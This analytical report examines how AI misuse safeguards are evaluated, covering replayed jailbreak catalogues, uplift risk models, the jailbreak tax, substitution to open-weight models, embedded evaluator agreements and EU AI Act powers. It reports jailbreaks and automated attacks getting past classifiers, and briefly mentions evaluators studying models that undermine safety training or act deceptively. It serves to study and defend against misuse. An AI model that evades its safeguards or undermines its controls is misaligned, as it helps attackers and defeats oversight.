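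A severity score also needs a date, because publication can quickly raise discoverability, and capability gain falls as freely available models improve. The four criteria leave out how likely the company is to notice someone using the jailbreak, which may determine whether an attacker gets a few answers or thousands.

### Replaying old jailbreaks

0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells a tool for testing models, keeps a catalogue of techniques that have worked before and runs all of them against each new model. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that 130 of the techniques still worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

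The test on Fable 5 ended early when Anthropic suspended access, so Hall treats 11 as a minimum. Replaying a fixed catalogue is an easy way to check whether a company has dealt with old problems, and a fall from 91 to 11 is large enough to suggest real progress. Like FAR.AI's templates, though, a fixed catalogue is little help in judging how a model would handle new attacks.

The counts are hard to interpret. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so 11 could be a large or a tiny share of it. Hall also doesn't explain what a jailbreak had to achieve to count as working, or how 0DIN treated requests that Fable 5 passed to Opus 4.8. The treatment of those requests could matter because 91 of the techniques worked on Opus 4.8. A technique that triggers Fable 5's classifiers might still get the user a harmful answer from Opus 4.8, though that model is less capable.

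The figure of 91 is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8, because a technique may work on one request and fail on most others in the same domain.

0DIN has a commercial interest in concluding that every model still has vulnerabilities, and Hall's post advertises 0DIN's scanner. The counts may still be right, and Hall credits Anthropic with the improvement. But the post's account of events calls for caution, because Hall blames Pliny's jailbreak for the suspension, whereas Anthropic and CNAS both trace the government's order to the work at Amazon.

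### What a count of banned accounts leaves out

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish reports on misuse they have detected and accounts they have banned. These reports describe real attackers with their own goals, which no bounty can supply. They can show what people tried to do with a model and how far they got before the company noticed. If someone got harmful help and was later banned, monitoring worked, but the layers meant to block the request had failed.

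Enforcement reports can't show what share of misuse a company catches. If a company bans 1,000 accounts for misuse, there may have been 1,100 such accounts or 100,000. If it bans 2,000 the following year, misuse may have doubled, detection may have improved, or the company may have started banning people for less serious violations. Some of the banned users may also have done nothing wrong.

A company's review of its own usage can find only the misuse that its methods recognise. After Pliny's posts, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a review of recent usage had found no evidence of anyone getting past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. This is useful to know because Anthropic can search conversations that outsiders never see. But if the review relied on classifiers similar to the ones that check requests in real time, it would tend to miss the same cases they do.

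Anthropic could do better than a single search, because it keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. Whenever it trains a stronger classifier, it can run the new one over the past month's traffic and count the harmful answers that the old one let through. That count would be a lower bound on what the safeguards missed, and Anthropic could publish it without revealing how the classifier works.

A company can also estimate its detection rate by planting test accounts. If 100 testers imitate misuse for a month and the company's ordinary systems catch 30 of them, the detection rate for that kind of behaviour is about 30%, with a plausible range of 21% to 40%. If the same systems caught 1,000 real misusers in that month, there were probably about 3,300 in total. The calculation works only if the testers behave like real misusers, and the most careful misusers are the hardest to imitate.

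A method biologists use to count fish in a lake can estimate how many misusers go undetected, without planted accounts. Suppose one detection method finds 200 misusers and a separate method finds 150, with 60 people on both lists. The second method found 60 of the first method's 200, or 30%. If it also finds 30% of all misusers, its 150 cases imply a total of 500. The two methods together found 290, so 210 went undetected.

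This estimate assumes that the methods fail independently, the same assumption that makes layered safeguards look too strong. If both methods mostly catch careless people, their lists will overlap more and the estimated total will be too low. The overlap would be more informative if one list came from outside the company, for example from police or attack victims, who don't rely on the company's classifiers to find cases.

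## From attack cost to an estimate of risk

AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers cost about $330, and one of its experts took over seven hours to jailbreak a well-defended system. Whether either figure would deter an attacker depends on what the attacker expects to gain. Someone who wants help with a nasty message won't pay $330, but a ransomware gang would if the jailbreak raised its chance of collecting $100,000 by even one percentage point, since that is worth $1,000 on average.

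AISI argues that once thresholds tie safeguard measurements to a level of risk, the measurements can guide decisions about releasing a model. To make that link, Clymer and colleagues propose an uplift model, which converts red-team results into expected damage per year. Uplift here means the harm people do with an AI assistant beyond what they would have done without it.

### The uplift model

The model covers novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It counts an attempt only if the person works on it for more than two weeks. Experts on the threat estimate how many such attempts happen each year (*a*), how much damage a success does on average (*D*), how long people are willing to keep trying, and how the chance of success grows with time. Then:

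risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *f*(*t*) is the distribution of the time people spend trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. Uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

The paper's printed equation for the risk with no assistant mistakenly uses the success curve for people with an unprotected assistant. It should use the curve for people with no assistant, which the paper defines a few lines earlier. Taken literally, the printed equation would compare the safeguarded assistant with an unprotected one. Because safeguards can only slow people down in this model, the uplift could never rise above zero, however dangerous the assistant was.

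The red team's results enter through a delay. With an unprotected assistant, a novice who makes *Q* requests a day has the *r*-th answer after *r*/*Q* days. Safeguards push this back to *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*), where *E*(*r*) is the total time spent evading them to get *r* answers, including the time lost to bans. The novice's chance of success after *r* answers is the same as before, but it comes later:

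*p*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) with safeguards = *p*(*r*/*Q*) without safeguards

### A worked example

Suppose an attack requires 100 answers and a novice can use 10 a day. With an unprotected assistant, the novice needs 10 days. If evading safeguards adds 30 days, the novice needs 40.

Suppose also that the time people are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 days, so the share who will persist for at least *t* days is e^(−*t*/20). That share is 61% for 10 days and 14% for 40 days.

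We can turn these shares into a risk by assuming that 20 people a year make an attempt, that anyone who gets all 100 answers has a 5% chance of success, and that nobody succeeds with fewer. Getting all 100 answers without an assistant takes 60 days.

| | Days needed | Share who persist | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 40 | 14% | 0.14 |
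| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 61% | 0.61 |

The uplift is about 0.09 successes a year with safeguards and 0.56 without, so the safeguards remove about 85% of the uplift. If each success does $100 million of damage, the assistant adds about $9 million of damage a year instead of $56 million.

The same arithmetic shows that safeguards that take seven hours to break can add little deterrence. If a novice could find a universal jailbreak in one seven-hour day and then use it freely, the attack would take 11 days and 58% would persist, barely fewer than with no safeguards. If finding the jailbreak took ten times as long, the attack would take 20 days and 37% would persist.

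The result also depends on the distribution of willingness, which Clymer and colleagues would get by surveying experts. Here are three distributions with the same mean of 20 days:

| How long people are willing to spend | Persist with no evasion | With 30 extra days | With 100 extra days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone exactly 20 days | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Exponential, mean 20 days | 61% | 14% | 0.4% |
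| Nine in ten average 10 days, one in ten averages 110 | 42% | 9% | 3.7% |

When evasion takes 100 extra days, the third population has about nine times as many people still trying as the second. Strong safeguards mostly deter people who were never very committed, so the remaining risk depends on a small, determined group whose size is hard to estimate from a survey.

### When everyone gets the same jailbreak

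If someone posts a universal jailbreak that takes a minute to apply, evading the safeguards for 100 answers takes less than two hours. The whole attack again takes about 10 days, the share who persist returns to 61%, and the expected number of successes rises more than fourfold.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a failure of this kind. Attempts begin at random times, the safeguards hold for many months, and then a universal jailbreak defeats them completely. People who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the pace possible without safeguards. In the worked example, if evasion time builds up evenly, someone who is 20 days in when the jailbreak appears has 50 answers and needs five more days instead of 20.

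In the simulation, risk took three months to pass the acceptable threshold. The hypothetical developer's rule is to improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month of seeing the risk approach that threshold, so it would act in time. Both periods are illustrative, since Clymer and colleagues call the one month arbitrary and the three months come from example settings. A month is sometimes achievable, since Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 in June 2026 and brought it back with a new classifier 19 days later.

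The month starts when the developer notices the problem, though. If a jailbreak circulates privately for more than two months first, the risk can pass the threshold before the deadline. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. A widely reported jailbreak might well attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and if attempts doubled, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.61 to 1.2.

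Another problem is that an attacker can stockpile answers. Someone with a list of 100 questions could ask them all on the afternoon the jailbreak appears and would still have the answers after a patch a month later. The model's cap on useful answers per day excludes this possibility. The cap is plausible for someone in a laboratory who learns what to ask next only by failing at the current step, but much less plausible for someone who can plan the questions in advance.

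### Testing the other assumptions

The red team tries to get answers to a set of requests that experts chose to represent the path to harm. In the model, attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant. But people who keep getting blocked will look for ways to make fewer requests. If a novice can find 60 of the 100 answers in textbooks just as quickly, only 40 requests have to get past the safeguards. Evasion then adds 12 days instead of 30, and 33% of attackers persist instead of 14%.

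Models may also answer some useful questions without any resistance. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with access to several leading models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with both harmless and harmful uses. The companies may have meant to allow many of those answers. For such questions *E*(*r*) is close to zero, which a test set of flagrantly harmful requests would miss.

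Clymer and colleagues take more care over the red team. They would hire people for their record of evading safeguards, pay them for success, give them no shares in the company, and replace those who do much worse than the others. The testers can attempt the easiest requests first and can resubmit an answer, seeing its score each time. A real novice gets no score and may lose weeks to a wrong answer. These choices should make *E*(*r*) too short for a novice and so overestimate the risk, which is the safer error. They don't help with a group of specialists, which the model doesn't cover.

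The model also treats attempts as independent. Its average number of successes can be right even if luck is correlated across attempts, as long as one attacker's work doesn't shorten another's. Attackers constantly violate this condition by sharing jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues account for this sharing by letting the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker might.

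Harms that need only a few answers are the hardest case. If an attack needs three answers instead of 100, and evasion time shrinks in proportion, the safeguards add less than a day and reduce the share who persist from 99% to 94%. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for such harms, and they leave open the question of threats that develop too fast for the developer to respond. Some cyberattacks probably develop that fast, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into AISI's simulated network in less than a day.

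### How uncertain the inputs are

Clymer and colleagues call their work "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think an uncertain model is generally better than none, but advise caution when a conclusion depends on its details. Choosing pessimistic values throughout only partly solves the problem, because a model that keeps raising false alarms would burden companies for no benefit.

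The assumption that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes is a doubtful simplification. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes nine cyber risk models that treat the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack as separate factors. All four contributed to the increase in risk, and none was the main cause across the scenarios. A model that holds the number of attempts and the damage fixed could therefore miss much of the increase. The paper recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions.

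Some evidence supports the focus on time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial with novices, found that AI access reduced the time and number of tries people needed to grow cells successfully. But participants who used AI more did no better than those who used it less, so the number of answers someone extracts may be a poor guide to their progress.

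Success in a laboratory also does not necessarily lead to a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as high if a future trial of this kind showed a fivefold uplift.

An alternative is to ask experts to estimate the final risk directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports 46 specialists' estimates of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if companies also had to keep model weights private and defend against jailbreaks, and DNA suppliers had to screen their customers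 and orders. Together these measures remove about 90% of the increase, but the forecast doesn't show how much of that is due to the jailbreak defences.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) work backwards from an acceptable level of harm. For several kinds of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. To keep that figure below $1 billion, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under public access. With the safeguards in the worked example, 22% of the attackers who would otherwise have persisted still do. To reduce that share to 1.5%, the safeguards would have to add 84 days of evasion to an attack instead of 30.

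The 1.5% target is very uncertain because it depends on an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage, which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Those figures would give targets of about 7% and 0.7%. The calculation also leaves out what defenders gain from AI. Anterola and colleagues say they had no source for how well different access controls work and chose those values themselves. They want audits to replace these values with measured rates for jailbreaks, evasion of monitoring, false acceptances by identity checks and stolen accounts.

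### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

An attacker who gets past the safeguards may get a worse answer than an ordinary user would. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with questions that have known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions about biology and mathematics, for example by rewording school maths problems to be about bombs, and then jailbroke the models. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

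jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

The measure of lost accuracy counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so an attack that often fails to get an answer isn't mistaken for one that makes the answers less accurate. Some of the eight attacks barely reduced accuracy, while one reduced a model's accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku the loss reached 26%, even though some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time. Larger Llama models didn't lose less accuracy than smaller ones.

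Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reached the opposite conclusion about stronger models. Their team at Anthropic tried 28 jailbreaks on several Claude models. These are the accuracies for the weakest model and for the strongest, which ran at maximum thinking effort:

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
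|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| DNA cloning | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

The average tax was 33.1% on Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% on Opus 4.6, and most of the Opus 4.6 tax comes from the cloning test. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

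The two studies may disagree because they used different attacks. Some of the 2025 attacks changed the question in ways that lost information, which no model can recover. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates that mostly disguise the question, and stronger models were better at working out the original. For each jailbreak, the researchers also tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

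Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, so the average loss of accuracy across all 28 matters less than the loss from the ones that still work. The most effective, AISI's automated attack, got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology requests past the classifiers and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse when they argue that the model is safe.

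In the worked example, a novice who can recognise a bad answer and ask again needs about 108 answers instead of 100 if the tax is 7.7%. The attack then takes 43 days instead of 40, and 11% persist instead of 14%. At Haiku's tax of 33.1%, it takes 60 days and 5% persist. This correction applies only to tests that don't measure whether answers are correct, such as FAR.AI's. Clymer and colleagues' scores already reflect quality, so subtracting the tax from them would count it twice.

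Small losses in accuracy can add up when each step relies on the last and the user can't spot mistakes. Based on Opus 4.6's scores on graduate-level science questions, a jailbreak lowers its chance of getting ten in a row right from 45% to 26%. In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues, nine jailbreaks cut Opus 4.6's score on long agentic biology tasks by 40% on average, with losses ranging from 2% to 76%. However, long tasks don't always lead to large losses. In OpenAI's CyberGym result, a jailbreak barely lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

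### Moving to a less protected model

An attacker who finds one model too well protected can use another. Suppose novices need 40 days with the protected model but can get to the same point in 15 days with a weaker model that has no safeguards. They will switch to the weaker model, and 47% of them will persist instead of 14%. Making the first model's safeguards ten times as strong would not lower that 47%.

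The switch also changes what counts as uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Clymer and colleagues describe their baseline in one place as the risk if the assistant isn't released, and in another as the risk with no AI assistant. With the weaker model already available, the expected number of successes is 0.47 a year whether or not the protected assistant exists. The protected assistant's developer could truthfully say that releasing it adds no risk, but a government would still face nine times the risk it would face without either model.

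Less protected models are often good enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, only several months behind the leading closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an August 2025 test of practical biology knowledge in which OpenAI's open-weight model scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model. In AISI's fraud tests, "uncensored" open-weight models gave noticeably more help than models with safety training, though text models overall gave fraudsters limited help.

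Switching to an open model can be difficult, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that running and adapting the largest open models takes expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. Novices can still switch to another company's hosted service, which takes no technical skill, and FAR.AI's results suggest that some of these services are much easier to jailbreak than others.

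*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the same problem for decisions about releasing a model's weights. Restricting a model delays only people who have no other route to a comparable one, and every extra route shortens the expected wait. Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after about 1.43, so a restriction can delay defenders for longer than attackers. Commey also finds a use for safeguards that experts can remove, because they may still deter opportunists.

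Whether one model is an adequate substitute for another depends on the task. Commey points out that a model can replace another for finding software flaws and still be unable to carry out a whole intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the simulated network that both Astra models broke into. An attacker who needs that ability can't go back to the older model, so until a less protected model can do the same, Astra's safeguards delay the attacker by the full time it takes to evade them.

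## What outside evaluators may see and publish

An evaluator's agreement with a company can prevent the evaluator from testing a layer of safeguards or publishing a result. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, with far more access than any customer has. So far, evaluators have mostly used that access to study questions other than how well the safeguards around public products stop misuse.

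### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, was getting employee-like access. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

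The first results came with a wider restriction that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. This was perhaps because the work began under older terms. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. METR still published a partial disagreement, agreeing that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but saying it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

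A related METR report, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, also had redactions, and the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to explain them. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers, and declined to give it to the committee. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

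Neither report measures the safeguard stack. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) does include testing model safeguards in the remit of Accenture, a consulting company. But Anthropic gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, so Accenture may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses Anthropic.

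### Inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI published a list of four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine, including the safeguard stack. As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, assessors with grey-box access would check whether the safeguards survive jailbreaks and whether they stop the model from giving attackers real help in cybersecurity and biology. Companies would get time to fix the problems found before publication and could ask for redactions.

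The agreements that followed left the safeguards of deployed systems for later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards "for models during training and internal use", which excludes the deployed system that customers use.

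- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their own safety training or the controls on them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, setting its own priorities within the agreed access. It has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring again.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests of deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
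- Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential.

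Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about terms. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the unredacted report, so somebody outside the company's management will at least be able to compare it with the redacted version.

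Transluce says this isn't employee-like access, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

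For someone who wants to know how hard it is to misuse ChatGPT, the lack of Slack access matters less than the fact that the assessment didn't cover that topic. An assessor who could read every internal message but had no mandate to attack the public system would still produce no attack success rate for it.

### Government institutes and paying customers

AISI attacks the safeguard stack, but much of what the public knows about its tests of OpenAI's safeguards comes from OpenAI. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it reports the findings of government institutes and other testers in its system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI therefore writes the summary of how AISI broke its safeguards and chooses how much detail to include. AISI publishes some work itself, such as its automated attack on classifiers, but the terms under which it tests each product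 seem to be largely private.

If a group buys ordinary API access, nobody outside the group can redact or delay its report. But the group has to guess which layers of safeguards it is testing, and the company can close its accounts.

| Evaluator | Who sets the scope | Who can redact or delay | Are public misuse safeguards tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Agreed with Anthropic; covers risks, incidents and practices | Anthropic can redact preset categories | Not in the November reports |
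| Accenture at Anthropic | Agreed with Anthropic | Less freedom to publish than METR | Yes, in its remit |
| The four assessors at OpenAI | Agreed with OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions and delays | Not in the first phase |
| AISI | Mostly not public | Mostly not public; OpenAI summarises some results | Yes |
| FAR.AI and other API customers | The tester, within the terms of service | Nobody | Yes, but only from outside |

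The evaluators with the best terms for access and publication have mostly studied something other than safeguards. Those who test safeguards either have little access or are less free to publish their findings.

### The five steps

AISI has proposed a process for judging misuse safeguards, together with a template that turns it into specific questions for developers to answer. Suppose a company wants to show that its assistant won't help novices break into networks. It would go through five steps:

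1. State the requirement. The company's usage policy may forbid users to carry out cyberattacks. The company turns this into a requirement that the safeguards must prevent users from doing so, and names the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards. The plan covers the system, access and maintenance safeguards, though the company needn't show every sensitive detail to everyone involved.
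3. Document the evidence. This can include red teaming of the whole stack or of single layers, fixed sets of test prompts, and automated attacks. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or check what the company gathered.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were strong enough at launch.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The company writes down its justification, lets outside reviewers criticise it, and possibly publishes a redacted version.

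The order is useful because most published results belong to step 3. A reader can't tell whether "no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours" is enough evidence without the requirement from step 1. It may be enough if the safeguards only need to stop novices, but not if they need to stop a professional ransomware gang that will work on the problem for six months.

A weakness of the process is that the company chooses its own requirement and makes the final decision. It could set a very low requirement and meet it. Writing the requirement down at least lets outsiders object that it is too low.

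### What published results leave out

Readers of a safeguard evaluation first need to know which safeguard layers were on. AISI stated clearly that it had disabled the cyber safeguards for the test in which GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its simulated network, but a headline about the result may omit this. Outside evaluators who can't tell whether a layer was on should write "unknown" so that readers don't assume it was. Evaluators should also report whether testers could lose their accounts, as AISI reported for its automated attack on classifiers.

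Testers can easily supply dates and model versions, and some do. Timm and colleagues date their leaderboard results to the week of 13 July 2026, name each model version and compare some versions with their predecessors. The attacker's budget, such as Anthropic's 1,000 bounty hours for Claude Fable 5, is harder to find.

Failed attempts matter as much as successful ones. AISI's experts broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round, but OpenAI's system card doesn't include how many ideas they tried each time. The safeguards would be much stronger if the experts tried 300 ideas per round than if they tried three.

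Fixes before release cause a subtler problem. OpenAI says it fixed everything its private red teams found in GPT-5.6, but a reader can't tell how much was left. The fish-counting method would give an estimate if OpenAI published how many jailbreaks each team found and how many of them more than one team found:

| | Team A | Team B | Found by both | Estimated total | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
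| Case 1 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 4 |
| Case 2 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 60 | 40 |

In both cases the company can truthfully say that it fixed every jailbreak that was found, but in the second, about 40 probably remain. As with misusers, the estimates are too low because separate searches tend to find the same easy cases, though a fix for one jailbreak may also stop others. Publishing the counts wouldn't reveal how any attack works, so secrecy is a poor reason for omitting them.

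### When the stack changes after the test

A company can change its safeguards without notice, so a published result may describe safeguards that are no longer in place. If the company makes a change that matters once a month on average, at random times, the chance that a result still describes the current safeguards is about 63% after two weeks and 5% after three months. Readers can estimate this chance themselves if the result is dated and they know roughly how often the company makes such changes.

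Repeating test prompts can reveal changes to a system's safeguards, as it did in SecureBio's biology tests. A tester could send the same 200 borderline but harmless requests every week and record which ones the system blocks. A change in the results suggests that a filter has changed. Harmless requests are less likely than harmful ones to get the tester's account banned.

Using the same prompts each time makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose the system blocks 20 of 200 requests one week and 26 the next. With different prompts each week, that difference could easily be luck, but with the same prompts the tester can count how many requests switched between answered and blocked. If six became blocked and none became answered, the chance of a split this uneven is about 3%, assuming switches in either direction are equally likely. If ten became blocked and four became answered, the net change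 is still six, but the chance of a split at least this uneven is about 18%, so the tester shouldn't conclude much.

Companies could learn to recognise a fixed set of prompts, so the tester should keep the set private, replace part of it regularly and use several accounts. If the system's responses to harmless requests change, the tester learns only that something about the system is different. Someone has to attack the system again to find out whether its safeguards are now stronger or weaker.

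Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the open-model host Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A small group with ordinary accounts can run a repeatable test every week, whereas Transluce's access to OpenAI lasts six weeks.

Evaluators would have less need to work out for themselves what changed if the company issued change notices. A notice could give the date, the safeguard layer, the subject and whether the change made the system stricter or looser, without revealing the threshold. Anthropic showed this is possible when it announced the new cyber classifier for Fable 5 in July and the looser biology safeguards in August. The main objection is that attackers could learn from a notice of looser safeguards when to try again. The company could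 avoid this by notifying evaluators immediately and the public after a new round of tests.

### Whether to publish the attack

There is a strong case for withholding a working jailbreak, because publishing it lets people use it who lack the expertise to develop one. FAR.AI published shortened examples of harmful answers and gave the affected companies the unredacted transcripts privately.

Waiting for a fix before publishing a jailbreak reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly, because companies patch the wording that circulates, so they adapted the underlying ideas instead. Many of their adaptations worked. A criminal could adapt a patched jailbreak in the same way, or try the original on another company's unpatched model.

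A reader who can't see the attacks used in a test can't judge how strong they were. A company could test its safeguards against weak attacks, and readers couldn't tell its excellent score from one earned in a serious test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. The paper is about the risk of losing control of AI, for which no settled measurements exist. Misuse safeguards are easier to check, because a second tester can send the same requests and count the harmful answers.

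Much of this conflict goes away if the first evaluator gives the details to a second evaluator instead of the public. The second evaluator reruns the attack and publishes only whether the results were similar. The first evaluator can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report, which is a short code calculated from its contents. The code doesn't reveal the attack, but anyone who later receives the report can use it to check that the report hasn't been changed.

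Companies also withhold things for reasons other than danger. White's letter to Parliament cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping other developers. Those may be good reasons, but they don't justify hiding how many hours a red team worked or which classifiers were on. When an evaluator reports a redaction, it should say whether the reason was security, privacy or business. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens by stating that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. Safeguard evaluations could include a similar statement with almost no extra work.

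### What the European Commission can examine

Private agreements require the company's consent, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to act without it. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose AI models. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, or to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act when the documents provided aren't enough.

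To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work. Under Article 101, a provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider to reduce that risk. The Commission can also restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn.

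The text mostly refers to models, which leaves some doubt about how far the powers cover classifiers, bans and identity checks. But Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks, and the safeguard stack is a large part of how they do that. Under Article 92, the AI Office can also ask about a provider's internal testing and "internal safeguards" in a dialogue before any request for access. The Commission therefore has a good basis for asking which layers exist and how the provider tested them.

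The public may learn little from the answers. Article 78 protects trade secrets and other confidential information, and Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to publish an evaluation. The Commission could still choose the scope itself and insist on access to the stack as deployed to customers, which no embedded assessor can do.

### What a readable evaluation should report

- The harm the safeguards are meant to prevent, and the attackers they are meant to stop
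- The product, model version, settings and access tier, with the dates of testing
- Each layer as on, off or unknown
- Whether the company could ban or slow the testers' accounts, and how many it closed
- Anything the testers could see or do that a customer can't
- The number of testers, their experience, the hours each worked, and the money and queries they used
- What counted as a success, who judged it, and how often the judge was wrong
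- All attempts, including failures and near misses
- Results for the bare model on the same requests, and the rate of false refusals
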